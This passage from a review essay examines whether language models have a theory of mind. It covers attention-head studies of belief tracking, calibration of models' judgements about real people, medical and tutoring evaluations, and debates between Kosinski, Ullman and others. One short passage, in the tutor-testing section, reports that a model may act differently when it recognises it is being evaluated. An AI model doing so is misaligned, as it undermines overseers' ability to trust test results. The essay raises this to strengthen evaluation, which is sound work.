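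Sahin and colleagues applied this logic to Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the work on Gemma-2-27B. They wrote belief and photograph versions of three stories, including one about a taco truck, and a third version in Python code.

| Version | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves the truck | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find it? |
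| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before Bob moves the truck | A photographer takes a picture after Bob moves the truck | Where does the photograph show it? |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps the old item. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so any change to `a` shows up in `b` too.

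The researchers patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads at the final word. To find heads that signal that a representation differs from the world, they paired stories with the same answer. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away, and in the other it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She will go to Elm Avenue in both. Copying the answer from the story in which Alice is away into the other would change nothing, but copying a signal that her belief is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both stories.

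The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A largely separate group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The researchers found this second group using pairs in which the answer changed but the divergence did not. For pairs in which both changed, the sum of each head's two separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with its combined effect.

Sahin and colleagues then compared the divergence heads across the three versions. The heads' effects in the belief version correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph version and at 0.90 with those in the Python version. The photograph and Python effects correlated at 0.85. Most heads have little effect in any version, so these correlations mainly show that the same few heads matter each time.

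Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference between up-to-date and out-of-date prompts in each version, and used it to steer 22 divergence heads while the model answered belief questions. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Each extra logit in favour of one answer over another multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

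On belief questions, the direction from belief stories moved the score by 20.9 logits towards the wrong location, the one from photographs by 23.2, and the one from Python by 15.6. Giving the heads one another's directions had almost no effect. The belief direction transferred less well to the other tasks. It had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the Python direction's effect on Python questions.

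One rival explanation is that the heads signal where in the text to find the answer, since the out-of-date location always comes first in the belief and photograph stories. The researchers used Python programs to separate the two possibilities. In one set of programs, the heads' activity tracked position much less well than it tracked whether `b` was a copy, but in another set it tracked position better. Because the results were mixed, they also ran a patching test in which the answer was at the same position in both programs. The heads' effects were still at least about 90% of their usual size, so position doesn't explain most of the effect.

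The divergence signal also only partly determines the answer. Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the model's activity between false-belief and true-belief stories. When they added this difference to the activity just before the answer-retrieving heads in true-belief stories, those heads attended more to the old location than to the current one, but the model named the old location only 31% of the time. When they subtracted it from the activity at the same point in false-belief stories, the model named the current location only 5% of the time.

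### Early layers and belief heads

Two other studies from 2026 claim to have found where models handle beliefs. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) used dialogues in which two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. They took the activity from one layer of a model, put it into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each person wanted, believed and intended. The answers were best when the activity came from the early layers, so Li and colleagues conclude that these layers encode mental states.

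The evidence doesn't support this conclusion. Using activity from layer 0, where Llama-3-8B's processing starts, the second copy identified one negotiator's desires 37% of the time. With activity from the best layer it reached 41%, and the ordinary model reached 40%. Layer 0 activity is still close to the raw text, so the second copy probably inferred the desires itself. Li and colleagues also trained the early layers to give better answers, and the model's negotiating replies improved. This shows that training can help, but not that the untrained layers already represented what people wanted.

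*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes an AI system that plans and runs experiments on other models. For example, the system told the small model Pythia-1B that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although the final was in New Jersey. It then asked either where the final is or where James believes it is.

Switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the fact questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Switching off random heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that different heads matter for the two kinds of question.

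This result is weak evidence that any of the heads represents a belief. The prompt states what James believes, so the model can answer by copying "Los Angeles". One head may help it copy from the prompt, while the other three help it use facts from training. A version of the false-photograph control would test this by adding a poster to the prompt that gives the city as Los Angeles. If switching off the "belief" head also ruins answers about the poster, the head isn't specific to beliefs.

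### Does a general-purpose mechanism count against theory of mind?

Saying what a photograph shows doesn't require a theory of mind. If Qwen uses the same heads for photographs and beliefs, then a model with no grasp of minds could pass a simple false-belief test. Beliefs, unlike photographs, can also change. Alice might hear from a friend that the truck has moved, or guess that it has gone to the market because it is Saturday. A signal that something is out of date doesn't represent either of these changes.

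On the other hand, an ability doesn't need its own dedicated mechanism. A shopkeeper uses the same arithmetic to add up prices and to count the days until a delivery, and we still say she can do both. Premack and Woodruff's definition requires only that an individual attribute mental states, whether or not part of the brain is dedicated to doing so. If the dissenters about the brain scans are right, people may also rely on general-purpose memory for these stories, and we would hardly say that they lack a theory of mind.

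The belief-specific part may also come earlier in the text than Sahin and colleagues looked. Before any head can signal that Alice's belief is out of date, the model has to infer from the story that she didn't see the truck move. For the photograph, it has to infer that the photographer took the picture too soon. The researchers patched only the final word, and the model could have made these inferences by then. They acknowledge that they may have missed belief-specific circuits.

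Theory of mind can also share parts of a network with other social abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes experiments that switch off the parts most responsive to beliefs and measure the effect on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about what speakers mean. The study presents the results as evidence that the two abilities are connected. But its two methods for choosing the parts agreed on only about half of them, so it is uncertain which parts produce the effects.

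The shared mechanism is better evidence about whether the model computes the answer as people do than about whether it has the ability. In people, activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what another person believes, whether or not the belief is true. Qwen's divergence heads do nearly the opposite, since they signal that a representation is out of date without specifying its content. If the usual interpretation of the brain scans is correct, Qwen gets the answer differently from people.

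A story in which Alice misses the truck's move and Carla sees it would be more informative. The model would have to connect the signal that something is out of date with Alice and not with Carla, so a general signal would not be enough. Sahin and colleagues call this an important target for future work. They also suggest that the divergence signal selects the old or the current location and a lookback then fetches it. Ordering labels like those in the restaurant stories could connect the signal to the right person. Both groups studied Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers could look for all of these steps in one model.

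### From short stories to live use

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and outsiders can't run such experiments on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the weights. The models answered in a word or two. A reasoning model might write "Alice did not see the truck move" before it answers, and researchers would then have to edit that text as well, because it would contain part of the model's record of her belief.

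The stories are also simple. Nearly all involve one person's belief about one fact, with no beliefs about beliefs and no series of changes. Sahin and colleagues have not tested whether the attention heads they studied matter in more varied stories, such as those from ExploreToM.

Prakash and colleagues used only samples that the model answered correctly, so they couldn't check whether the labels are also wrong when the answers are. Harding's criterion about misrepresentation suggests making this check. Ullman's transparent bag would be a good first test. A model that wrongly answers "chocolate" may have an internal state for the wrong belief, or it may have one for the right belief and fail to use it.

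None of these studies intervened while a model was working with someone, as the proposed Hanabi experiment would. A researcher could also try this with an open model that manages Tom's calendar. In one run, Tom hasn't opened the message about room 9, and the model sends him a reminder. In another, Anne has told him about it in the lift, and the model sends nothing. The researcher copies activity from the run with Anne into the run without her. If the model then sends no reminder, the activity influences what it does for Tom as well as what it writes about him. She should also check that the model still reminds a colleague who hasn't heard about the room, in case the copied activity stops it from sending any messages.

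## What evidence would justify relying on a model's reading of real people?

Suppose a school wants a language model to tutor its pupils and choose what to explain next by working out what each pupil has misunderstood. The school needs evidence for the reliability claim, which is that the model identifies these pupils' misunderstandings accurately enough to tutor them and is no more confident than it should be.

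A model's success with stories doesn't justify relying on its reading of real people, because the writer of a story decides what a character believes and gives the reader enough detail to work it out. A real pupil who types "ok, got it" may have understood, or may just want the lesson to end. Nobody else can be certain which, and a pupil with a misconception usually doesn't know she has one.

Some mistakes about real people also do more harm than others, whereas every wrong answer on a test loses the same mark. In a lesson, explaining something the pupil already knows may waste five minutes, while missing a misunderstanding may spoil the next month's work.

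### How confident the model should be

Any model will sometimes be wrong about people, so its confidence matters as well as its accuracy. A model is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true:

Brier score = average of (P − O)²

P is the probability the model gave, and O is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

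Suppose that in each of 100 conversations the model gives a 90% probability that the pupil has misunderstood, and it is right in 70. Each of the 70 correct judgements scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 30 wrong ones scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is 0.25, the same as the model would have scored by giving 50% every time. Giving 70% every time would have scored better, at 0.21.

Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, use a formula that splits the expected score into the variation in the outcome itself and the forecaster's own error. If an outcome has a 70% chance of happening and the forecaster gives it 90%, the variation is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the error, which is the penalty for overconfidence, is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04.

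A model that gives every pupil a 70% chance of having misunderstood avoids that penalty and is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which pupils need an explanation. A more useful model might give a 90% chance to 60 of the pupils, of whom 54 have misunderstood, and a 40% chance to the other 40, of whom 16 have. This model is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.15.

When a model acts on its reading of a person, it matters how likely that reading is to be right. Suppose the model can send a pupil back to last year's unit. This wastes four lessons if she had understood, but if she had misunderstood and isn't sent back, she loses one lesson. Sending her back is worthwhile only if the probability that she has misunderstood is above 80%, because at 80% the expected losses are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1).

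| What the model says | Brier score | What it does | Lessons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 pupils | 0.25 | Sends everyone back | 120 |
| 70% for all 100 pupils | 0.21 | Sends nobody back | 70 |
| 90% for 60 pupils and 40% for 40 | 0.15 | Sends 60 back | 40 |

The ranking could change if the errors had different consequences. If a missed misunderstanding wasted four lessons and a needless repeat wasted one, a school using any of the three models would have everyone repeat the lesson, and the best forecaster would have no advantage. A school therefore has to know how it will use the model's judgements before it can say how good they need to be.

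### Judging feelings in real conversations

Sicilia and Alikhani tested GPT-4o and six other chat models from 2024 on three existing collections of conversations between people. The models had to estimate, as a probability, how sure a speaker was of something, such as liking the person they had just met.

| Conversations | What the speaker was more or less sure of | Where the right answer came from | Average improvement on guessing the mean |
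|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over camping supplies | Being satisfied with the deal | The speaker's own rating | 2.0% |
| Video calls between strangers | Liking the other person | The speaker's own private rating | 0.5% |
| Booking hotels and restaurants | Being satisfied with the service | Ratings by outside readers | 4.2% |

The last column gives the reduction in squared error compared with a forecaster who predicts the average answer for everyone. That forecaster is calibrated but useless and scores 0%, while a perfect one scores 100%. GPT-4o's best score was 6.8%, on the bookings.

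Even these small improvements depended on correcting the models' estimates. Across the tests, the original estimates were wrong by 45 percentage points on average, much worse than guessing the mean. Sicilia and Alikhani therefore used 100 conversations with known answers to fit a straight line that converted each model's estimates into better ones. This fixes a model that is consistently too confident, but it can't add information that the model lacks. The original estimates had a correlation of only 0.14 with the right answers, so the best line is nearly flat and the corrected estimate for each person is close to the average.

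People weren't much better on the video calls, where their judgements of how much the other person liked them beat the average by 2.7% after the same correction. They had the whole conversation to judge from, while the models read only the first 5,000 tokens of transcripts that averaged about 11,000. Strangers are usually polite to each other, so the conversations may contain few clues to what they really feel. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models are worse than people at reading others.

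The models did best on the bookings, where their answers were scored against an outside reader's impression of the text. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that this is because people making a booking have good reason to show what they want, whereas negotiators hide it. But agreeing with another reader is also easier than being right about the speaker.

The ratings also may not measure how sure people were, since a person can be completely sure of liking someone a little. Speakers rated how much they liked someone, and the researchers turned each rating into a probability by comparing it with the other ratings.

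For a tutor, the most relevant result is about what Sicilia and Alikhani call false uncertainty, the gap between how sure someone is of something and how likely it really is. If Ben is 90% sure that his partner likes him and the true probability is 60%, the gap is 30 points. Estimating this gap is a version of the false-belief task that uses real people and degrees of belief. On the video calls, none of the chat models estimated it better than guessing the average would, even after correction. The best specially trained method improved on that guess by 0.3%. The researchers didn't measure how well people do at this.

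### Users who are wrong

A tutor also needs to distinguish what a pupil believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this called KaBLE, with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one type of question, a user says, for example, that he believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, although the capital is Canberra.

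The 2025 version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models, all of which had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Ignorance of the facts doesn't seem to be the reason, since the newest models tested were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*.

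These questions test only a small part of theory of mind, because the user has already said what he believes and the model doesn't have to infer it. R1 may have answered a different question, whether Sydney is the capital, because its developers trained it to correct mistakes. The earlier results from Suzgun and colleagues fit this explanation. Models got 80.7% right on questions about a third person's beliefs but only 54.4% on questions about the user's own. A model that had no concept of a false belief should do badly on both, while one that avoids seeming to agree with a mistaken user would do worse on the second.

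A high score on KaBLE would not show that a model can infer beliefs a user hasn't stated, but a low score is still a warning to the school. If a pupil writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, a tutor that replies only with the correct answer corrects the mistake but misses the clue to why she made it. Researchers could check for this by asking the model separately what the pupil believes and whether it is true.

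### A good model can still fail its users

Even a model that knows its subject and converses fluently may not help people much. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

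The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Situation | How often someone or something named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
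| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |
| A second language model plays the participant and gives a final answer | 60.7% |

Participants who used a model were less likely than those who didn't to name a relevant condition, and no more likely to choose the right course of action.

About a quarter of the correct suggestions disappeared because participants and models didn't exchange enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant apparently withheld information on purpose to test the model.

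The larger loss came afterwards, when participants ignored the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

This study is only indirect evidence about theory of mind, because nobody asked the models what the participants knew or thought. Someone who reads people well would notice when a message leaves something out, or when a patient hasn't grasped which suggestion matters. But a model could ask about missing symptoms by following a checklist, and a participant might ignore good advice because he distrusts computers.

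The results from simulated participants give reason to be wary of testing a tutor on simulated pupils. The simulated participants scored much higher than people, and they named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios from people. The three models tested date from 2024, and today's models have far more medical knowledge. That could help with choosing the right course of action, which the three models did only 56.3% of the time by themselves. But they could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, and their users still usually failed to. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests and leave open whether the people using them will.

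In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, a study of 667 people, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) found that working with GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and working with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They measured theory of mind in the users, not the models. People who were better at working out others' perspectives did better with the AI, though not when they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann also report that moment-to-moment changes in a user's perspective-taking affected the quality of the model's replies.

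A person and a model can work well together because the person is good at judging what to tell the model. If a school tests an AI tutor on confident pupils who explain their difficulties clearly, it may credit the model with insight that the pupils supplied. The tutor's insight matters most for pupils who can't say what they don't understand, and they will struggle more than others to make up for a lack of it.

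### Longer conversations

People reveal what they know and want gradually, and they change their minds. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did worse when users' intentions became clear only over several messages. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes current models' inferences about mental states as limited in stability and reliability, and argues that most methods for improving them treat those states as fixed. A model used as a tutor has to notice when a confused pupil has caught up, or when one who seemed to understand has started to guess. Researchers should therefore check the model's judgements at several points in a conversation.

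*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) has a model write the user's next message as a probe of its awareness of the interaction. Researchers could compare that message with the one the user actually sends, which would test the model's reading of the user without interrupting them. A match would show that the model had anticipated the user's words, but a message like "ok, got it" is easy to predict and tells us little about what the user thinks.

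People may also mistake a model's sympathetic manner for an accurate reading of their emotions. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in virtual psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy, 2.16 against 1.22. But on five objective measures of clinical competence, the strongest specialised medical model averaged 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. The experts also scored higher for interviewing patients to find out what was wrong. None of these scores isolates how accurately anyone read a patient's feelings, so they are only indirect evidence about theory of mind.

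### Testing a tutor

An adequate study would start from one decision. Suppose the school's tutor teaches decimals to eleven-year-olds and has to decide whether a pupil has one of two common misconceptions. Some pupils think a longer decimal is always larger, so they judge 0.35 to be larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. Others think a shorter decimal is always larger.

The researchers need a measure of what each pupil believes that doesn't depend on the model. They can use pairs of numbers for which each belief leads to a different set of answers:

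| What the pupil believes | Larger of 0.4 and 0.35 | Larger of 0.3 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Longer is larger | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Shorter is larger | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A pupil with the "shorter is larger" rule would appear to understand if judged only on the first pair. A pupil who guesses will match any given row a quarter of the time, so the quiz should have six or more pairs. A teacher who hasn't seen the model's judgement could also interview some of the pupils to check that the quiz identifies their beliefs correctly.

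At several points in the lesson, the model records a probability for each misconception. The pupil takes a version of the quiz straight afterwards, before the model can explain anything and change her mind. The model doesn't see her answers. The researchers then compare its Brier score with the score for always stating the average rate.

The pupils in the test should be like those who will use the tutor, including weak readers, pupils who are still learning English and pupils who say very little. An overall figure can hide a problem with one group. Suppose the model has 80% confidence in each judgment and is right 80% of the time overall, but 84% of the time for fluent English speakers and 64% for the one pupil in five who is still learning English. Its confidence is calibrated on average but much too high for the pupils learning English.

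Finding such a gap takes a fairly large sample. With 200 judgements, each about a different pupil in the smaller group, the margin of error around 80% is about 5.5 percentage points. With 20, it is about 18, and the researchers could easily miss the gap.

Human tutors should make the same judgements on the same scale. Some should read the model's conversations with pupils, to test whether they or the model make better use of the same evidence. Others should teach similar pupils themselves, because a tutor in the room can see a pupil frown and choose what to ask her. If the model does as well as the second group, the school has little reason to reject it for being imperfect.

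A simpler alternative is to give every pupil the quiz. If it takes two minutes and the model's guesses are mediocre, the tutor should ask. Inferring what a pupil thinks is worth the risk only when asking is too slow or constant questions would discourage her.

An accurate reading of a pupil doesn't guarantee a better lesson either, as Bean's medical study suggests. The researchers could randomly assign half of the pupils to a tutor that acts on its judgements about them and half to the same tutor with a fixed order of topics, then test both groups a month later. If the first group has learned no more than the second, the school gains nothing from the model's readings of pupils.

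As far as possible, all of this should happen in ordinary lessons, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's own documentation that in 43% of transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made.

After the release, the school should keep giving the quiz in a random sample of lessons, because the developer may update the model and pupils may learn that typing "I don't get it" brings easier questions. The school should also decide beforehand how bad the results must be for it to stop using the tutor's judgements.

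### Relying on a model without knowing how it works

An AI tutor that passed such a study might still have no internal state that represents what a pupil believes. It might rely on how long she takes to reply and how often she writes "I think". Even so, the school could reasonably use the tutor to identify pupils who have misunderstood decimals, because the study would be direct evidence that it can do so.

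The evidence would cover only this decision, these pupils and this version of the model. If the model treats spelling mistakes as a sign of confusion, it could work well in one school but fail in another where many pupils have dyslexia and understand decimals. If engineers could show that the model works out each pupil's rule from her answers, the school would have some reason to expect it to work for pupils unlike those in the study. Without such evidence, the school has to run the quiz again whenever the pupils or the subject change.

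## Why do researchers who accept the same results disagree?

Researchers who disagree about whether a language model has a theory of mind often accept the same results. Kosinski and Ullman, for instance, agree that GPT-3.5 did well on ordinary false-belief stories and went wrong when the containers were made transparent. Kosinski thought something like theory of mind might have emerged in such models, and Ullman thought it probably hadn't. Part of this disagreement comes from mistakes in reasoning, but part of it would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

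### Either the models have it or the tests were never valid

In an early version of his preprint, Kosinski gave two possible explanations for the models' success. They might have developed the ability to attribute mental states. Or they might have found unknown patterns in language that lead to the right answers without it. In that case, he argued, psychologists would have to re-examine both the tests and decades of conclusions drawn from them, for "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" Set out in steps, the argument is:

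1. Psychologists accept false-belief tasks as valid tests of theory of mind in people.
2. Language models pass these tasks.
3. Therefore, either language models have a theory of mind or the tasks were never valid, even for people.

A test can be valid for children and not for language models. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot that passes the mirror test by following a rule about red dots, without recognising itself. Psychologists can still use the test with children, who don't follow the robot's rule. Hu and colleagues think that researchers have come to treat passing the Sally test, being able to attribute a false belief and having a theory of mind as the same thing. That may be harmless with children, but it isn't with a system that might pass without having a theory of mind.

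Three-year-olds usually fail the Sally-Anne test, so what they learn from hearing stories isn't enough to pass it. A language model has read far more stories than any child has heard, and it may pass the test in a way that children can't.

The robot example shows that Kosinski left out a possibility, but not that language models are like the robot, whose engineer knew the test and wrote a rule for it. Kosinski's question about people is also fair, since Quesque and Rossetti doubted many of the classic tests before anyone gave them to GPT-4. In later revisions, Kosinski dropped the either-or choice. He now thinks models probably solved some tasks by recalling similar stories and others by chance or through language patterns, and asks what would follow if they solved the rest by tracking what the characters believed.

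### Kosinski's replies to his critics

Kosinski responds to the objection that models remember similar stories by arguing that they would still need something like theory of mind to adapt a remembered answer to his true-belief controls. This is too strong, because a model could also adapt the answer by following a rule with exceptions for when a character looks inside or is told. He adds that the eleven models' scores on his two types of task had a correlation of 0.98, and suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, lies behind both. But his models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would correlate across that range, just as height correlates with vocabulary in a group that runs from toddlers to adults.

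Ullman turned two of the forty tasks into eight altered stories that GPT-3.5 failed. Kosinski answers that finding a few tasks a model can't solve doesn't prove that there are none it can, or show how common the solvable ones are. This doesn't address Ullman's point, because he was testing whether the model had been right for the right reason, not estimating how many tasks it could solve.

Kosinski also argues that no experiment can prove that a model lacks theory of mind. No experiment can strictly prove that a model has it either, but results can make either conclusion more or less likely. Rushing explains in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (2024) that if passing a test would make us more confident that a model has an ability, failing it must make us less confident.

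His best reply compares GPT-3.5's failure with transparent containers to a test item that poor children failed because they didn't know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5 may likewise have failed because it didn't understand transparency. Later experiments by Pi and colleagues partly support him. But his reply doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 predicted that Mark would look for the cat in its old place even though Mark had moved it himself.

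Kosinski also considers the philosopher John Searle's argument that no computer program can understand anything. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Kosinski agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but compares the room to a single brain cell. If someone replaced every cell in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator did exactly what the cell used to do, Kosinski thinks the replica would understand Chinese and have a theory of mind, although none of the operators would. On this view, theory of mind must appear somewhere between one room and the whole replica, and he leaves readers to judge whether current models have reached that point. If he is right about the replica, a system made of simple rule-followers can have a theory of mind.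 We would still need evidence about the particular system, because a network of rooms could also just look up answers.

### From right answers to a human-like process

PsyPost (2025) quotes Kosinski's argument that a program can't predict what people will write unless it models the psychological processes behind their words. He concludes that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind".

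Prediction doesn't always require a model of the cause. A harbour master can predict high tide from years of records without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Learning to predict people's words may well push a model towards representing what they think, but we can't tell from the accuracy of its predictions whether it has done so, or whether it does so as people do.

Researchers who study reasoning have the same argument. De Varda and others found that the more text a reasoning model writes before answering a problem, the longer people tend to spend on the same problem, and they concluded that the models' reasoning behaviour aligns closely with people's. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that this conclusion assumes a causal link. Long sums take longer than short ones both on paper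 and on an abacus, even though the two methods work differently.

### From one failure to absence

After showing that GPT-3.5 failed his altered stories, Ullman wrote of what is inside language models that "it's probably not Theory-of-Mind" (quoted by Keller and Eisenmann in *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). He did say "probably", and Shapira and colleagues go further when they treat a single failure as decisive. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument the robustness strategy and set it out roughly like this:

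1. If a model has a capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. Therefore, we should be less confident that it has the capacity.

This version is reasonable because it only lowers our confidence, by an amount that depends on what else could explain the failure. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so its mistake may come from the form of the input rather than from an inability to count.

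People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody concludes from this mistake that they can't tell Moses from Noah.

The first step of the argument also holds only if the capacity is enough to pass the task. A theory of mind alone isn't enough for the transparent bag task, because the model must also know that people can see through clear plastic.

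van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, recommend looking at how confident a model is in a wrong answer. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 51%, it has only narrowly missed the right one. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% for the transparent bag, which is hard to dismiss as a near miss.

### From a difference to a lack

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and others wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", and couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener (quoted by Rushing).

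Unlike a model that only reads, a child learns about minds partly by talking to people. But this difference in how they learn does not show what either has learned. Kosinski points out that insects, birds and mammals developed wings independently. van Dijk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained only on lists of moves from a board game came to represent the state of the board. A model might similarly learn something about readers from what people write to one another. Many later models have also learned from people's ratings of their replies, which is a little closer to having a listener.

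In *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "artificial theory of mind" for an ability that resembles the human one in performance but works differently internally. They don't treat this difference as a deficiency.

Bender and others worried about anthropomorphism, our readiness to see a mind in anything that talks. In the 1960s, people formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form is to overlook auxiliary demands that hide a model's competence. Another is to deny that a model's method is real competence because people use a different one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the two tendencies mirror-image errors, and a researcher who is aware of one can still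 make the other.

### Three definitions, three verdicts

Suppose that everyone stopped making these mistakes. They could still disagree, because they define theory of mind differently.

*Position* defines a capacity by the problem it solves, whatever the method. On this definition, an agent that adapts well to others has functional theory of mind even if it has no internal model of their minds. *Position* supports this with a result from reinforcement learning that methods which build a model of their surroundings can produce the same range of behaviour as methods which don't, so requiring an internal model would not distinguish any particular kind of behaviour.

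That result is about what the methods can do in principle. After limited training, two systems that have behaved identically so far may still behave differently in a new situation, which is one reason to care how they work. Oddly, the definition also implies the simple program that counted its opponents' moves in rock-paper-scissors had more functional theory of mind with those opponents than Llama-2 70B, because it did far better against them.

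Hu and colleagues care more about whether a model performs the same kind of computation as people do. By that definition, a model that understood everyone perfectly, but by a method unlike ours, would not have a theory of mind. We also can't settle whether any model has one until psychologists work out how people understand each other.

Muchovej and colleagues require a theory, meaning one coherent, abstract and consistent account of how mental states cause behaviour. It doesn't have to be the human one, or even correct. The narrowest definition that Hu and colleagues describe is stricter, because it requires the human process as well as a theory.

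| System | Defined by what it does | Defined by the human computation | Defined as a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that reads people accurately through thousands of separate shortcuts | Has it | Lacks it, unless people do the same | Lacks it |
| A program that always assumes people avoid what they want | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it |
| A woman who reads others well by imagining herself in their place | Has it | Has it, if most people do the same | Arguably lacks it |

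More testing would not settle these cases, because everyone already agrees on what the two programs and the woman do.

Hu and colleagues argue that both sides can be right, because most of the positive evidence is about matching people's answers and most of the negative evidence is about matching the process people use. This is slightly too simple, because some of the negative evidence is also about answers. When GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" for the transparent bag, the answer was wrong, and it also cast doubt on the model's method. A model can match people's answers on Kosinski's stories but not on Ullman's, so even people who care only about behaviour have to say which stories they mean.

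The choice between definitions also depends partly on facts that researchers could find out. Muchovej and colleagues expect a model with a real theory of mind to make more dependable inferences about people. Researchers could test this by taking models that score equally on ordinary tests but differently on consistency, and comparing them on unfamiliar tasks. If the more consistent models did better, even someone who cares only about what a model can do would have a reason to want it to have a theory of mind.

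### Is there one capacity to have?

All three definitions treat theory of mind as one thing, but research with people gives some reason to doubt that it is. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Warnell and Redcay gave children and adults several theory-of-mind tasks and found that scores on different tasks were only weakly related. People who are good at spotting a faux pas, for instance, may be no better than others at reading expressions.

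Perhaps these tasks measure several separate skills. But unreliable tests would also produce weak correlations, as a standard formula shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests had reliability as low as the Hinting Task's in nonclinical groups (0.55), a true correlation of 0.5 between the underlying skills would show up as about 0.28. Easy tests also weaken correlations, because scores hardly vary when nearly every adult gets full marks.

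Weak correlations matter more for language models than for people. Nearly all adults can both follow a false-belief story and take a hint, even if those who are best at the first aren't the best at the second. We can therefore safely assume that a stranger who can do one can do the other. We don't have this background knowledge about models. If theory of mind is not a single capacity, whether a model has it may depend on which skill we mean.

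### Where to start when the evidence is incomplete

Researchers who agree on a definition still need a starting assumption. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend Morgan's canon, the preference for explanations in terms of "lower" mental processes. They therefore want researchers to rule out learned associations and deliberate training on theory-of-mind tests before crediting a model with theory of mind.

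Because newer models improved so suddenly, some researchers suspect they were deliberately trained on false-belief tests. They suggest that a model has probably had such training if it wrongly infers a false belief when the container is transparent. But a model that had picked up the usual pattern from the web would make the same mistake.

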